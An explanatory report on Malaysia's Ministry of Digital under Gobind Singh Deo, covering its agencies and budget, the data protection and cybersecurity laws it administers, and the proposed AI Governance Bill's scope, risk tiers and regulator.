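# Gobind Singh Deo and the AI Policy of Malaysia's Ministry of Digital

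## What is the Ministry of Digital, and what does Gobind Singh Deo control?

The Ministry of Digital is the Malaysian federal ministry in charge of government IT, the digital economy, personal data protection, part of cybersecurity and much of the country's artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim created it in December 2023. Gobind Singh Deo, a lawyer and long-serving member of parliament, has headed it from the start.

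Gobind matters to AI policy mainly because of what his ministry is drafting and building. It developed the proposed AI Governance Bill through a small unit, the National AI Office (NAIO), and launched a national body, AI Malaysia, in late July 2026. The government wants Malaysia to be an "AI nation" by 2030. According to The Star's *Digital Ministry launches five-year plan to drive AI nation goal* (2026), the ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030 sets five targets towards that goal. Malaysia has no AI statute yet, so for now Gobind relies on older tools: approval of government IT projects, a privacy regulator, grants, and persuasion of other ministries.

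### The split of December 2023

Until 12 December 2023 a single Ministry of Communications and Digital, under Fahmi Fadzil, covered telecoms, media and the digital economy. Anwar split it in the first cabinet reshuffle of his premiership. Fahmi stayed on as Minister of Communications, and Gobind, then a backbencher, returned to cabinet to head the new Ministry of Digital. His ministry took over the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), the domain-name registry MYNIC, the Personal Data Protection Department and the technical agency CyberSecurity Malaysia.

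The largest part of the ministry is the National Digital Department, which moved over from the Prime Minister's Department. It was previously the Malaysian Administrative Modernisation and Management Planning Unit (MAMPU), which had run the computerisation of the civil service. The department accounts for 823 of the ministry's 1,194 posts in the Ministry of Finance's *Anggaran Perbelanjaan Persekutuan 2026*, the federal spending estimates. Apart from it, Gobind has a fairly small policy office and a handful of agencies.

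According to the Ministry of Finance, the Ministry of Communications kept telecoms infrastructure, government information, broadcasting and creative content. It also kept the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates networks and online content. Gobind said soon after his appointment that some of the job scopes still needed clarifying.

Gobind previously held the powers over media and telecoms that Fahmi holds now. He was Minister of Communications and Multimedia under Mahathir Mohamad from May 2018 until the government collapsed in February 2020. He first entered Parliament in 2008 as member for Puchong and has sat for Damansara since 2022. In March 2025 he became national chairman of the Democratic Action Party (DAP), one of the parties in Anwar's governing coalition. The chairmanship makes him a senior figure in the coalition, although Anthony Loke holds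 the party's chief executive post, secretary-general.

### The agencies and their powers

The National Digital Department (JDN, from its Malay name) runs digital services and infrastructure that government agencies share, and it leads the effort to move public services online. Its products include the MyGOV Malaysia app. Gobind said in The Star's *More govt services on MyGOV app this year, says Gobind* (2026) that the government planned to add more services to the app by the end of 2026 as it links services across ministries.

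JDN also has some control over other ministries' IT projects, because it issues the procedure agencies must follow to get technical approval for new systems from government ICT committees. *Surat Tatacara Pelaksanaan Tatakelola Projek ICT bagi RMKe 13 RP2* (2025), JDN's procedure letter for the 2027 budget year, covers projects funded by federal development or operating money, public-private partnerships and systems that agencies build in-house. The guidelines behind it went to the secretary-general of every ministry on 30 April 2024. Federal agencies' AI purchases would presumably go through the same committees, which gives Gobind's ministry some say over AI in government even without an AI law, although technical approval is not the same as a safety review.

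The Personal Data Protection Department is far smaller, but it is the part of the ministry with legal powers over private companies. It oversees the registration of businesses that handle personal data and monitors and investigates their compliance with the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 (PDPA), Malaysia's main privacy law. It has 48 posts and a budget of just under RM6 million for 2026, in a country of about 34 million people. That may be too little to investigate many companies seriously. Both departments are part of the civil service, and the ministry funds them from its own operating budget.

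MyDIGITAL Corporation, which receives an annual grant from the ministry, coordinates national plans but does not regulate. Its statement *Budget 2026* (2025) measures the budget's spending against two of these plans, the Malaysia Digital Economy Blueprint and the National Fourth Industrial Revolution Policy. The corporation also has a practical role in training, leading an AI council for industry with the government talent agency TalentCorp. The national news agency Bernama reported in October 2025 that small firms would get an extra 50% tax deduction for AI and cybersecurity courses that the council recognises.

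MDEC is the promotion agency for the digital industry. It seeks investors, gives companies a "Malaysia Digital" status that can bring tax incentives, and runs grant schemes with development money from the ministry. Companies that ignore MDEC miss out on these benefits but face no penalty. According to Bernama, the largest of its grant schemes in the 2026 budget is the Malaysia Digital Acceleration Grant, which provides RM53 million to speed up the adoption of technologies such as blockchain, AI and quantum computing.

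CyberSecurity Malaysia helps victims of cyber incidents, tests products and certifies organisations. The ministry's 2026 targets in these areas include resolving 92% of cyber cases and having 80 organisations, products or systems certified for information security. The agency draws on both the operating and the development budget. A separate regulator enforces the Cyber Security Act 2024, the law on the security of critical systems.

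The last two members of the group are state-founded companies. Digital Nasional Berhad built Malaysia's first 5G network and sells capacity on it to mobile operators, and MYNIC manages internet addresses ending in .my. Neither has its own line in the ministry's 2026 estimates.

### The budget

The ministry's allocation for 2026 is RM1,358.6 million, up from RM1,307.3 million in 2025. The 2026 total consists of RM248.5 million for operations and RM1,110.1 million for development projects. The table shows each body's combined operating and development funding, based on Ministry of Finance figures.

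| Purpose | 2026 allocation (RM million) |
|---|---|
| Digital government services (development projects) | 920.9 |
| National Digital Department (operations) | 88.7 |
| MDEC, including the RM53 million grant scheme | 73.0 |
| MyDIGITAL Corporation | 29.1 |
| CyberSecurity Malaysia | 27.4 |
| NAIO | 9.0 |
| Personal Data Protection Department | 6.0 |
| Everything else | 204.6 |
| Total | 1,358.6 |

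About two-thirds of the ministry's money goes into building digital services for the government, so by spending it is mostly a government IT ministry. AI policy is a small part of that spending.

The size of that item is unclear. Bernama reported that Gobind put NAIO's allocation at RM18.1 million when the budget came out, but the estimates have only one line in the office's name, for RM9 million. The rest may be listed under another heading. Even the higher figure is little more than 1% of the ministry's budget. Gobind's figure for the country's cybersecurity, RM30 million, is closer to the estimates, where CyberSecurity Malaysia's two lines total RM27.4 million.

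The ministry has listed the digital ecosystem, local tech talent and a "future-ready workforce" as its priorities for 2027, according to The Star's *Digital Ministry pushes AI nation goal under Budget 2027* (2026). One sum is public, and it is the RM34 million allocated through MDEC for animation and digital games, reported in The Star's *Govt allocates RM34mil for digital creative ecosystem development in 2027, says Gobind* (2026). It covers one set of programmes, so it gives little indication of the ministry's total budget. In August, before the budget came out, Gobind said AI Malaysia needed significant funding to bring in expertise, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Studying Incentives To Promote AI Use In 2027 Budget* (2026).

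### Where his authority stops

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI), not Gobind's ministry, issued Malaysia's voluntary national guidelines on AI governance and ethics in 2024. MOSTI was still involved in AI a year later, when its deputy secretary-general, Norsham Abdul Latip, spoke publicly about the budget's push for AI and innovation in The Vibes' *Budget 2026 accelerates innovation and AI ambitions* (2025). An AI law from the Digital Ministry would therefore cover an area where another ministry already has its own guidelines and officials.

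The Ministry of Communications oversees online content. If someone posts an AI-generated scam video on a large platform, MCMC is the regulator that takes action against the platform. The Star's *MCMC seeks RM600mil in damages from Google* (2026) reported that in November 2026 MCMC was seeking RM600 million from Google over gambling, scams and harmful material on YouTube. MCMC said the sum would compensate it for the staff and resources it had used to deal with more than 50,000 harmful items, and it blamed Google's alleged systemic failure to act. Gobind's ministry can regulate how a company handles personal data, but it has no comparable power over what people post.

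Responsibility for some AI hardware also falls under the Communications Ministry. When Anwar presented the 2026 budget, he assigned MCMC to build a "Sovereign AI Cloud", computing capacity for AI under national control. Bernama reported the project's value as RM2 billion, which is more than the Digital Ministry's entire budget for the year. MCMC was also to set up an AI research centre with Multimedia University.

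Fahmi was still Communications Minister in late November 2026, when he spoke about preparing telecoms networks for quantum-safe communication, according to The Star's *Fahmi* (2026). So the part of the security agenda that concerns those networks stays with him. The ministries also overlap on creative content, which is in the Communications remit, although the 2027 money for animation and games goes through Gobind's MDEC.

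Responsibility for cybersecurity is split between two agencies. CyberSecurity Malaysia, a technical agency, answers to Gobind, who can set its direction. The regulator is the National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA), which leads national policy and administers the Cyber Security Act 2024. NACSA began in 2017 under the National Security Council in the Prime Minister's Department, and its funding comes from outside the Digital Ministry, whose 2026 estimates contain no line for it.

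### How a bill becomes law

Gobind needs the support of Cabinet and then Parliament to impose anything binding on AI developers. A government bill normally starts in the ministry that wants it. Officials settle the policy, often consult the public, and draft the text with the Attorney General's Chambers. The minister can change or drop the proposal after a consultation. The draft then goes to Cabinet, where ministries with competing claims can object.

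The minister can table the bill, or formally introduce it in Parliament, only after Cabinet approves it. This usually happens in the Dewan Rakyat, the elected lower house, and this first reading is a formality. At the second reading, members debate the bill's principles and vote on them. They then go through the text in a committee stage, where they can amend it, and hold the final vote at the third reading.

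The 2027 budget, itself a bill, shows the pace at which legislation can move. The Dewan Rakyat approved it by voice vote on 29 October 2026 and moved on to committee debates (Dzulqarnain, *Budget 2027 breezes through Dewan Rakyat after CSA signing*, 2026). It passed its third reading without amendments four weeks later, on 26 November (Nambiar, *Dewan Rakyat passes 2027 budget*, 2026). It then had to go to the upper house, the Dewan Negara (Malaysiakini, *Dewan Rakyat passes Budget 2027 via voice vote*, 2026).

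A budget has a deadline that other bills lack, so this is a poor guide to how long an AI law would take. The Dewan Negara can delay a money bill for a month and an ordinary bill for about a year. After both houses have passed a bill, the king has 30 days to assent, and if he does not, the bill becomes law anyway. The government then publishes the Act in its official gazette.

A published Act may not take effect immediately, because many Malaysian Acts let the responsible minister set the starting date and bring different sections into force at different times. Where Gobind is that minister, he decides when companies have to begin complying. His AI Governance Bill is still at an early stage. The ministry put it out for public consultation in July 2026, and it still has to go through cabinet and Parliament.

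### The coalition dispute of 2026

Anwar's coalition came under strain that autumn. According to CNA's *Malaysia’s Transport Minister Anthony Loke resigns over former PM Najib’s conditional pardon* (2026), Loke resigned as Transport Minister on 19 September, a day after the king conditionally pardoned the former prime minister Najib Razak. DAP's leadership decided at an emergency meeting that Loke would resign and the party's other ministers would stay on. Anwar refused to accept the resignation. Analysts in CNA's *What lies behind Malaysian PM Anwar’s refusal to accept veteran minister’s resignation* (2026) thought that keeping Loke would spare Anwar a reshuffle and the risk of the coalition's collapse.

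Gobind kept his post throughout. On 5 December 2026, speaking as Digital Minister, he called data centres and stronger computing capabilities crucial to preparing Malaysia for advances in AI (The Star, *Development of data centres essential to master AI technology, says Gobind*, 2026).

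## What did he change in data protection and cybersecurity law?

Malaysia brought three laws on data and security into force between August 2024 and June 2025. Amendments to the PDPA put new duties on companies that hold personal data. The Cyber Security Act 2024 put security duties on the operators of critical computer systems, and the Data Sharing Act 2025 set rules for sharing data between federal bodies. Gobind's ministry administers the PDPA and the Data Sharing Act. He presented the cybersecurity bill to the Dewan Rakyat in March 2024, but the powers in it belong to the prime minister and NACSA.

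### The PDPA amendments

The Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) covers personal data in commercial transactions. Until 2025, it did not require a company that lost its customers' data to tell anyone. In June 2024, Gobind announced that he would compel companies to inform the authorities, one of seven points he wanted to put to Parliament, according to a report in The Sun quoted in *Malaysia's government to amend Personal Data Protection Act* (Dissent, 2024). He tabled the bill on 10 July, and both houses passed it by the end of the month.

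Malaysia's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024* let the minister choose when its provisions took effect, and they did so in three stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024 including cybersecurity regulation* lists them section by section. Minor administrative provisions began on 1 January 2025. The higher penalties, the security duty on data processors and the new rules on transferring data abroad followed on 1 April. The rules on breach notification, data protection officers and data portability began on 1 June.

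**Breach notification.** A "data controller", the company that decides how to use the data, must notify the Personal Data Protection Commissioner as soon as practicable once it has reason to believe that a breach has occurred. If the breach causes or is likely to cause significant harm, the company must also tell the people affected. The Act doesn't specify a number of hours or days for either step. The Commissioner's guideline of February 2025 does, and DLA Piper's *Malaysia guidelines issued on data breach notification* (2025) summarises the limits as 72 hours to notify the Commissioner and a further seven days to tell the people affected. A breach involving more than 1,000 people is of "significant scale", and the company must report it to the Commissioner even if significant harm is unlikely.

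DLA Piper counts the 72 hours from when the breach occurs, but under the Act the duty begins when the company has reason to believe there was one. The difference matters because companies often discover breaches weeks late. A company that misses the deadline must explain the delay in writing and attach evidence, which includes a timeline and internal communications about the incident, according to Hogan Lovells' *Malaysia imposes data breach reporting*.

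Controllers and processors (firms that handle data on a controller's behalf) must each appoint at least one **data protection officer**, who answers to them for compliance with the Act. The Act sets no size limit, but the Commissioner's guideline restricts the duty to larger-scale processing. The controller has 21 days to notify the Commissioner of the appointment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Q&A on appointment of data protection officer and data breach notification*.

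The right to data portability lets customers ask a company to send their data directly to another company of their choice. Gobind gave this as an aim of the bill when he tabled it, according to Scoop's *Proposed PDPA amendments* (2024). The right is subject to "technical feasibility and compatibility of the data format", so it may be of little use to customers when the two companies' systems are incompatible.

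Data processors, such as cloud hosts and payroll firms, now have their own legal duty to secure the data they handle for clients. Previously the duty lay with the clients, who had to obtain sufficient security guarantees from them.

Companies could previously send data abroad only to countries that the minister had listed in the gazette, unless an exception such as the customer's consent applied. Parliament deleted the list, and companies may now send data to any country that they judge to have a law substantially similar to the PDPA or an equivalent level of protection. The Commissioner issued a guideline on making that judgement on 29 April 2025. It covers standard contract clauses and binding rules within a corporate group, according to Rödl & Partner's *Part 4*.

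The amendments also added biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, to the category of sensitive personal data. The maximum penalties changed as follows.

| Offence | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Controller breaks a data protection principle | RM300,000, two years in prison, or both | RM1 million, three years, or both |
| Processor fails to secure data | None | RM1 million, three years, or both |
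| Controller fails to notify the Commissioner of a breach | None | RM250,000, two years, or both |

The old maximum fine was RM300,000, not RM30,000 as Scoop reported. The new section on data breaches has no penalty for failing to tell the people affected.

The maximum fine may matter less than the department's willingness to impose it. As of 2024, the highest "compound", a sum an offender pays to avoid prosecution, was RM108,000, according to Rajah & Tann's *The Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill 2024*. A security services firm paid it for breaking three of the Act's seven principles. The payment was about a third of the maximum fine for a single breach at the time and about a tenth of today's maximum.

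### The Cyber Security Act 2024

Malaysia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* protects what it calls national critical information infrastructure. These are computer systems whose disruption would harm a service essential to, for example, the country's defence, economy or public health, or would stop the government from functioning effectively. The Act covers eleven sectors, including banking, energy, transport, healthcare and government. According to NACSA, the prime minister brought it into force on 26 August 2024.

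A company comes under the main duties only after designation, which works in steps:

1. The minister responsible for cybersecurity appoints a "sector lead" for each sector, on the recommendation of NACSA's chief executive. There can be more than one.
2. The sector lead can ask an organisation for information about the design and function of its systems.
3. If satisfied that the organisation owns or operates critical infrastructure, the sector lead designates it and informs the chief executive. A private sector lead cannot designate a government body.

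The sector lead also writes a code of practice, which NACSA's chief executive must endorse. A designated operator must follow the code or prove that its alternative is at least as protective. An operator that does neither faces a fine of up to RM500,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

According to PwC's *Cyber Security Act 2024*, the operator must also assess its cyber risks every year and have an approved auditor check its compliance at least once every two years. It must send both reports to the chief executive within 30 days of completion. The maximum penalty for failing to do either is a fine of RM200,000 and three years in prison. The operator must also tell its sector lead within 30 days of making a material change to a critical system.

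Operators must report incidents much faster than under the PDPA. The *Cyber Security (Notification of Cyber Security Incident) Regulations 2024* (Attorney General's Chambers, 2024) require an operator to send an electronic notice immediately after learning of an incident, basic details within six hours, and a fuller account within 14 days of the first notice. The chief executive must then order an investigation and can direct the operator to take specific measures.

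The Act also requires anyone who provides or advertises a cybersecurity service prescribed by the minister to hold a licence from the chief executive. The penalty for operating without one is a fine of up to RM500,000 and up to ten years in prison. A company serving a related company needs no licence. Licensees must keep records of each job for at least six years, including who hired them and what they did. NACSA lists a directive extending the grace period for obtaining a licence.

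NACSA and the prime minister are responsible for enforcement. The minister can authorise public officials to investigate, and they can search premises without a warrant if waiting for one would endanger the evidence. Police officers also have enforcement powers. Prosecution needs the public prosecutor's written consent. Anwar signed the incident regulations and chairs the National Cyber Security Committee, which decides policy. Gobind sits on the committee as digital minister, alongside the ministers for finance, foreign affairs, defence, home affairs and communications.

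### A hospital loses its patient records

Suppose attackers lock a private hospital's servers and copy the records of 5,000 patients at 9 am on a Monday, and staff notice at once. The healthcare sector lead has already designated the hospital, so both laws apply.

| Latest time | Whom the hospital must tell | What it must report | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, immediately | NACSA's chief executive and the sector lead | That an incident has or may have occurred | Cyber Security Act |
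| Monday, 3 pm | NACSA, through its online command centre system | Type, severity, time and method of discovery | Cyber Security Act |
| Thursday, 9 am | Personal Data Protection Commissioner | The data breach | PDPA |
| Thursday of the following week | The 5,000 patients | The data breach | PDPA |
| Monday, two weeks after the attack | NACSA | Systems affected, the attackers' methods, impact and action taken | Cyber Security Act |

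The hospital would have to report to the Commissioner even if it had lost only 50 records, because health data is sensitive personal data. The guideline's examples of reportable breaches include a stranger's access to patients' medical records and a cyberattack that makes a hospital's records temporarily inaccessible, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Understanding Data Breach Notification Requirements under Malaysia's PDPA*.

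Being hacked is not an offence in itself. If the hospital told nobody, it would face fines of up to RM500,000 under the Cyber Security Act and RM250,000 under the PDPA. If it had also failed to take practical steps to protect the records, it would face up to another RM1 million under the PDPA's general penalty. The three maximum fines total RM1.75 million, or RM350 for each patient. Prison terms are also possible, and under the Cyber Security Act a director can face the same punishment as the hospital unless he proves a defence, such as that he did not know of the offence.

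Without the designation, the hospital would have to meet only the two PDPA deadlines. If an outside IT company held the records, that company could now be prosecuted itself for poor security, but the hospital, not the company, would still have to notify the Commissioner.

### The Cybercrimes Bill

A separate law, the Computer Crimes Act 1997, is aimed at punishing attackers. A new Cybercrimes Bill would repeal it. The bill had its first reading on 22 June 2026 (The Star, *Cybercrime Bill 2026 to strengthen digital security, tabled for first reading*, 2026), and the Dewan Rakyat passed it on 1 July. Sallehuddin and Rahim (2026) reported in *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better* that the bill would help Malaysia meet its obligations under two cybercrime treaties, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention and a newer United Nations convention.

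Deputy Prime Minister Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, not Gobind, defended the Cybercrimes Bill in the house, which suggests that the Prime Minister's Department, where NACSA began, leads on it rather than the Ministry of Digital. In *Dewan Rakyat passes Cybercrimes Bill*, Morden, Buang and Mazrul (2026) report that members of parliament raised concerns about surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and that Zahid replied that the powers were subject to checks and balances. He also denied that the government would use the bill to control political differences or restrict speech, according to Berita Harian's *Zahid* (2026).

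Kamarulzaman (2026) reported in *Cybercrimes Bill* that critics had wanted closer parliamentary scrutiny before the vote. Their concern about the pace was reasonable, since the Dewan Rakyat passed the bill nine days after its first reading. Analysts who spoke to Daniele (2026) for *Malaysia set for 'timely' overhaul of old law* were more favourable, and expected the bill to close gaps in the law and give the authorities greater reach against criminals overseas.

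### The Data Sharing Act 2025

Federal agencies hold a great deal of data on the same people, and Gobind wanted them to exchange it more easily. When the Data Sharing Act took effect on 28 April 2025, he said it would improve public services and create a process for data requests, according to The Sun's *Data Sharing Act 2025 takes effect today to boost public service efficiency*. The bill as tabled, Parliament of Malaysia's *Rang Undang-Undang Perkongsian Data 2024* (2024), sets out the procedure.

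An agency that wants data writes to the agency that holds it. It must specify the data, the purpose, the agencies involved and how it will handle what it receives. The permitted purposes are broad. They include making policy or services more efficient, responding to public emergencies or threats to health or safety, and serving "the public interest". A national committee can add others.

The agency holding the data then considers whether the purpose justifies sharing, whether sharing would go against the public interest, and whether the recipient has adequate security. It has 14 days to agree, agree with conditions, or refuse. If it needs longer, it must give its reasons and a new date.

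An agency asked to share data can refuse on many grounds. It can refuse to protect investigations, confidential informants or people in witness protection. It can also refuse because of national security, court proceedings, legal privilege, existing contracts, danger to someone's health or welfare, or weak security at the requesting agency. With so many grounds, an agency that doesn't want to share its data can probably find one.

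Gobind said that, as a safeguard, the National Data Sharing Committee strictly evaluates each application. But under the bill, the agency holding the data does that evaluation, while the committee makes policy and helps with difficulties. The National Digital Department's *Data Sharing Act 2025*, an official set of questions and answers, matches the bill. It says an agency takes a dispute to the department's director general first, and to the committee if the sides still disagree. The Digital Ministry's secretary-general chairs the committee, so Gobind's officials still have a large role in the system.

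An official who uses shared data for another purpose faces a fine of up to RM1 million, five years in prison, or both, as does a contractor who mishandles it. The agency needs the data provider's consent before bringing in a contractor. Even so, Sinar Daily's *Privacy under threat?* quoted cybersecurity experts who warned of greater risks to security and privacy. One of those quoted, Amirudin Abdul Wahab, head of Gobind's own agency CyberSecurity Malaysia, still called the Act a critical step forward.

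### The government's exemption

The main criticism of Malaysian privacy law is that the PDPA does not apply to the federal and state governments. The 2024 amendments kept that exemption. If the hospital in the example belonged to the Ministry of Health, the PDPA would not require it to tell the Commissioner or the patients about the stolen records. The Cyber Security Act does bind the federal and state governments, so a designated public hospital would have to alert NACSA, but these governments cannot be prosecuted under the Act.

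Gobind's closest answer to this criticism is the Data Sharing Act, which he said "promotes accountability while ensuring personal data remains safe". The Act puts criminal penalties on individual officials and requires agencies to report unauthorised sharing to the National Digital Department. But these rules mostly concern data that one agency has obtained from another. They give citizens no right to be told about a breach, and the Act does not cover state governments. The bill also requires agencies to manage their data in line with the Official Secrets Act 1972, which protects the state's information more than the citizen's. The criticism still holds, and it is more serious now that federal agencies can exchange data more freely.

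### The proposed data commission

On 13 August 2026 Gobind said the government was examining two Acts as it moved to set up a national data commission, according to The Star's *Govt examining two acts to establish national data commission, says Gobind* (2026). The commission would have powers to enforce rules on personal data, AI and other sensitive information. The Acts are probably the PDPA and the Data Sharing Act, the two data laws his ministry administers. A commission might have more staff and independence than the current department, which has 48 posts, but it matters just as much whether it could act against government bodies.

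The commission was still only a plan in early December. On 30 September, Gobind said Malaysia was building dedicated enforcement agencies to keep up with AI and products such as smart glasses (The Star, *Ramping up regulations on AI tech*, 2026). *Ahli Parlimen gesa kukuh kedaulatan data susulan risiko keselamatan* (Chung, 2026) reported on 2 December that one government MP and one opposition MP had called for stronger control over where data is stored, citing the spread of AI.

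The existing regulator has meanwhile published a draft framework of 43 sections on personal data in AI systems and asked for comments by 23 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Malaysia's data regulator sets 23 October deadline for AI framework comments*. The draft sets out duties for data controllers and for AI vendors that handle personal data, from a system's training to its retirement. An AI company could therefore face detailed privacy rules before Parliament votes on an AI law.

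## What would the AI Governance Bill require, and when could it become law?

The AI Governance Bill would turn voluntary principles into legal duties for organisations that build or use AI in Malaysia. In late November 2026, Gobind still described it to Parliament as a future measure. The main public account of its contents is the consultation paper that NAIO released on 10 July 2026, with three weeks for comments. The paper describes what the bill should do and contains questions for the public, so the wording of every duty could still change.

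### What the bill would cover

According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), NAIO defines AI as a capability or set of methods that lets a system perform functions resembling human thought, such as learning, prediction, language processing and recommendation. An "AI system" is the working product that delivers this capability, whether as a separate program, a module in another product or a remote service. The "AI lifecycle" runs from early development until the system's withdrawal. Read literally, these definitions cover a shop's sales forecasting software as well as a chatbot. NAIO asked respondents whether the definitions match the industry's understanding.

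The bill would apply to an AI system if any one of three conditions holds:

- Someone places it on the market or puts it into service in Malaysia.
- Someone designs, develops or uses it in Malaysia.
- A deployer established in Malaysia uses it, wherever the servers are.

A Malaysian bank that screens loan applicants with a model hosted in California would therefore come under the law, and the model's American developer probably would too. The consultancy Access Partnership expects the bill to reach any foreign platform that serves Malaysian consumers (*Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill*, 2026). Enforcement would be harder, because claiming jurisdiction does not by itself give Malaysia a way to collect a fine abroad.

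NAIO proposes two exemptions, one for individuals who use AI in their private or home life and one for systems that serve only defence or national security purposes. Rahmat Lim & Partners list no exemption for government departments, and Access Partnership reports that the paper identifies welfare decisions as a likely high-risk use. The bill may therefore apply to public bodies that the PDPA does not cover, but NAIO also asked whether to exempt more sectors or uses.

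### Developers and deployers

A developer is anyone who materially shapes what an AI system can do, how well it performs, what limits it has or what risks it may create. This includes a company that trains a model, adapts it for a particular use, builds it into a larger system or modifies it later. A deployer decides whether, where and how people use the system. One organisation can be both. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and would presumably become a developer too if it retrained the tool on its patients' scans.

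Both must have "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and data governance. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), this means actively applying the principles in proportion to the system's nature, context and potential impact. For instance, a company could not place important decisions entirely beyond human review, or blame the AI system when something went wrong.

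### The risk tiers

Further duties depend on how much harm a system could do. NAIO starts from four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and breach of any written law. It then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether anyone could undo it.

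| Tier | Systems | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable risk | Developed or deployed with intent to cause harm | Prohibited |
| 2. High risk | No harmful intent, but a risk of harm | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| 3. Low risk | No foreseeable material harm | Due regard for the principles, with lighter compliance |

The ban in the first tier depends entirely on intent. A very dangerous system whose makers mean well would only be classed as high-risk, and to ban a product, a regulator would have to prove what the company intended. The European Union's AI Act instead bans listed practices, such as social scoring. In February 2026, an MP asked Anwar whether Malaysia would adopt risk categories like the EU's. He replied that a risk and classification framework was already being included in the bill (Malay Mail, 2026).

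The second tier could be very broad because "contravention of any written law" includes minor breaches. A tool that writes advertisements, for example, might count as high-risk because it could break a labelling rule. NAIO probably has more serious uses in mind. Access Partnership reports that the paper also mentions clinical care, employment and critical infrastructure. The proposed regulator could spare trivial cases by tailoring requirements to a class of system or a sector, but neither law firm explains who would assign a system to its tier.

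In October Gobind said high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

### The duty of care and copyright

On 20 January 2026 the deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, told the Dewan Rakyat that the bill would also introduce a statutory duty of care for those who develop and implement AI systems, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Introduce Statutory Duty Of Care For Implementing Parties* (2026). Neither law firm's summary mentions this duty, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Wilson said the level of responsibility would depend on the system's risk.

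"Due regard" sounds weaker than a duty of care. A company might satisfy it by showing that it had considered safety and applied the principle in some way, whereas a duty of care would let a court ask whether the company did enough. In June, Gobind described something closer to a duty of care when he said the law would require "reasonable and appropriate governance steps" according to risk, so the ministry may still want one. The ministry has not yet decided whether a person injured by an AI system could claim compensation for a breach of that duty.

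On 12 February, Wilson said risk assessments, transparency requirements, audits and compliance measures would help the authorities find and act against AI systems that may infringe intellectual property, according to Newswav's *AI Governance Bill mandates risk management, accountability*. The bill would not replace the Copyright Act 1987. Later that month, Anwar said the bill would address the use of copyrighted data to train AI, according to Twentytwo13's *Existing Copyright Act to be enforced alongside new AI Governance Bill* (2026).

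These answers do not address the question that matters most to authors and AI companies: whether training a model on copyrighted work without a licence is infringement. That would presumably still depend on the Copyright Act. If it is infringement, the model could count as high-risk under the new law, because breaking any written law is one of NAIO's four harms.

### Incident reporting

NAIO proposes to define an AI incident as a failure, weakness, misuse, unexpected effect or near miss that causes or could cause AI-related harm. Developers and deployers would have to report every incident, and members of the public could complain directly to the regulator. A report would describe the incident, any foreseeable harm, the steps taken to contain it, the root cause if there is one, and the repairs.

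This duty is very broad, because nearly every AI product has weaknesses that could cause harm in some circumstances. A cautious company might report hundreds of them, which would make the serious cases hard to find. Rahmat Lim & Partners mention no deadline for reports, although the Cyber Security Act already requires basic details of a cyber incident within six hours.

The regulator would keep the reports in a central repository and look for patterns in them. Where a sector already has a comparable reporting system, NAIO wants to integrate with it rather than replace it. NAIO is still asking how the regulator and the sectors should coordinate and what information to collect.

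### The regulator and the penalties

A new Central AI Authority would oversee the law. Its safety work would include maintaining the risk framework, supervising assessments and supporting tests. It would investigate incidents, issue directions to reduce risks, publish guidance, and train public bodies and companies.

The authority could appoint existing regulators as "sectoral leads" and delegate powers to them. The central bank, for example, might write the AI code for banks. NAIO asked the public what powers these leads should have and whether the authority needs more functions or safeguards. Access Partnership warned that sectoral leads could produce inconsistent rules for companies that work in several industries.

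The authority or the sectoral leads would also run a sandbox, a supervised environment where companies can test AI systems before wider release. Baker McKenzie expects this to help smaller firms especially, because they could experiment before they have to meet all the rules.

Neither law firm lists any fines or prison terms. In February Gobind said the authorities could take enforcement action over negligence if AI systems are misused for fraud or threaten national security, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes* (2026). He gave no amounts for any fines. The bill's effect will depend largely on its penalties, since a ban on harmful AI would do little without them.

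### Why responsibility falls on people

Gobind argued in Parliament on 24 June 2026 that the law cannot hold an AI system itself to account, because AI has no legal personality or moral responsibility. He said responsibility must fall on the people and organisations that develop, provide, operate or use the system, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026).

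He also said the bill has to cover an AI system's whole lifecycle because a system that was safe at first can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems, or uses it in a new setting or on a different group of people.

The argument is sound but incomplete. A court cannot imprison a chatbot, and a chatbot has no money to compensate anyone. Under this approach, a company also cannot use its software as an excuse. The harder problem is how to divide responsibility among several companies that contributed to the system. NAIO proposes that accountability should depend on a party's degree of control, but a developer and a deployer could easily disagree about who had more.

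### The "two-pronged" approach to deepfakes

On 22 June the government MP Wong Shu Qi asked whether the bill would explicitly address deepfake child abuse material, identity impersonation and intimate content shared without consent. According to Bernama's *Govt Adopts Two-pronged Approach To Tackle Content Misuse, Draft AI Governance Bill* (2026), Gobind replied that existing laws would punish people who misuse content, and the bill would add measures to prevent misuse.

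Gobind said the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, the Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 and the Online Safety Act 2025 already apply to such material, even when someone makes it with AI. The bill would act earlier, through controls on a system's design, training data, security and human oversight, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). For example, before launching an image generator, a company might have to assess the risk that users will make fake nude pictures and add safeguards.

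Two days later Gobind added that the government did not intend to regulate AI output directly. This was a narrower aim than in February, when he had said a legal framework was essential to regulate AI-generated content.

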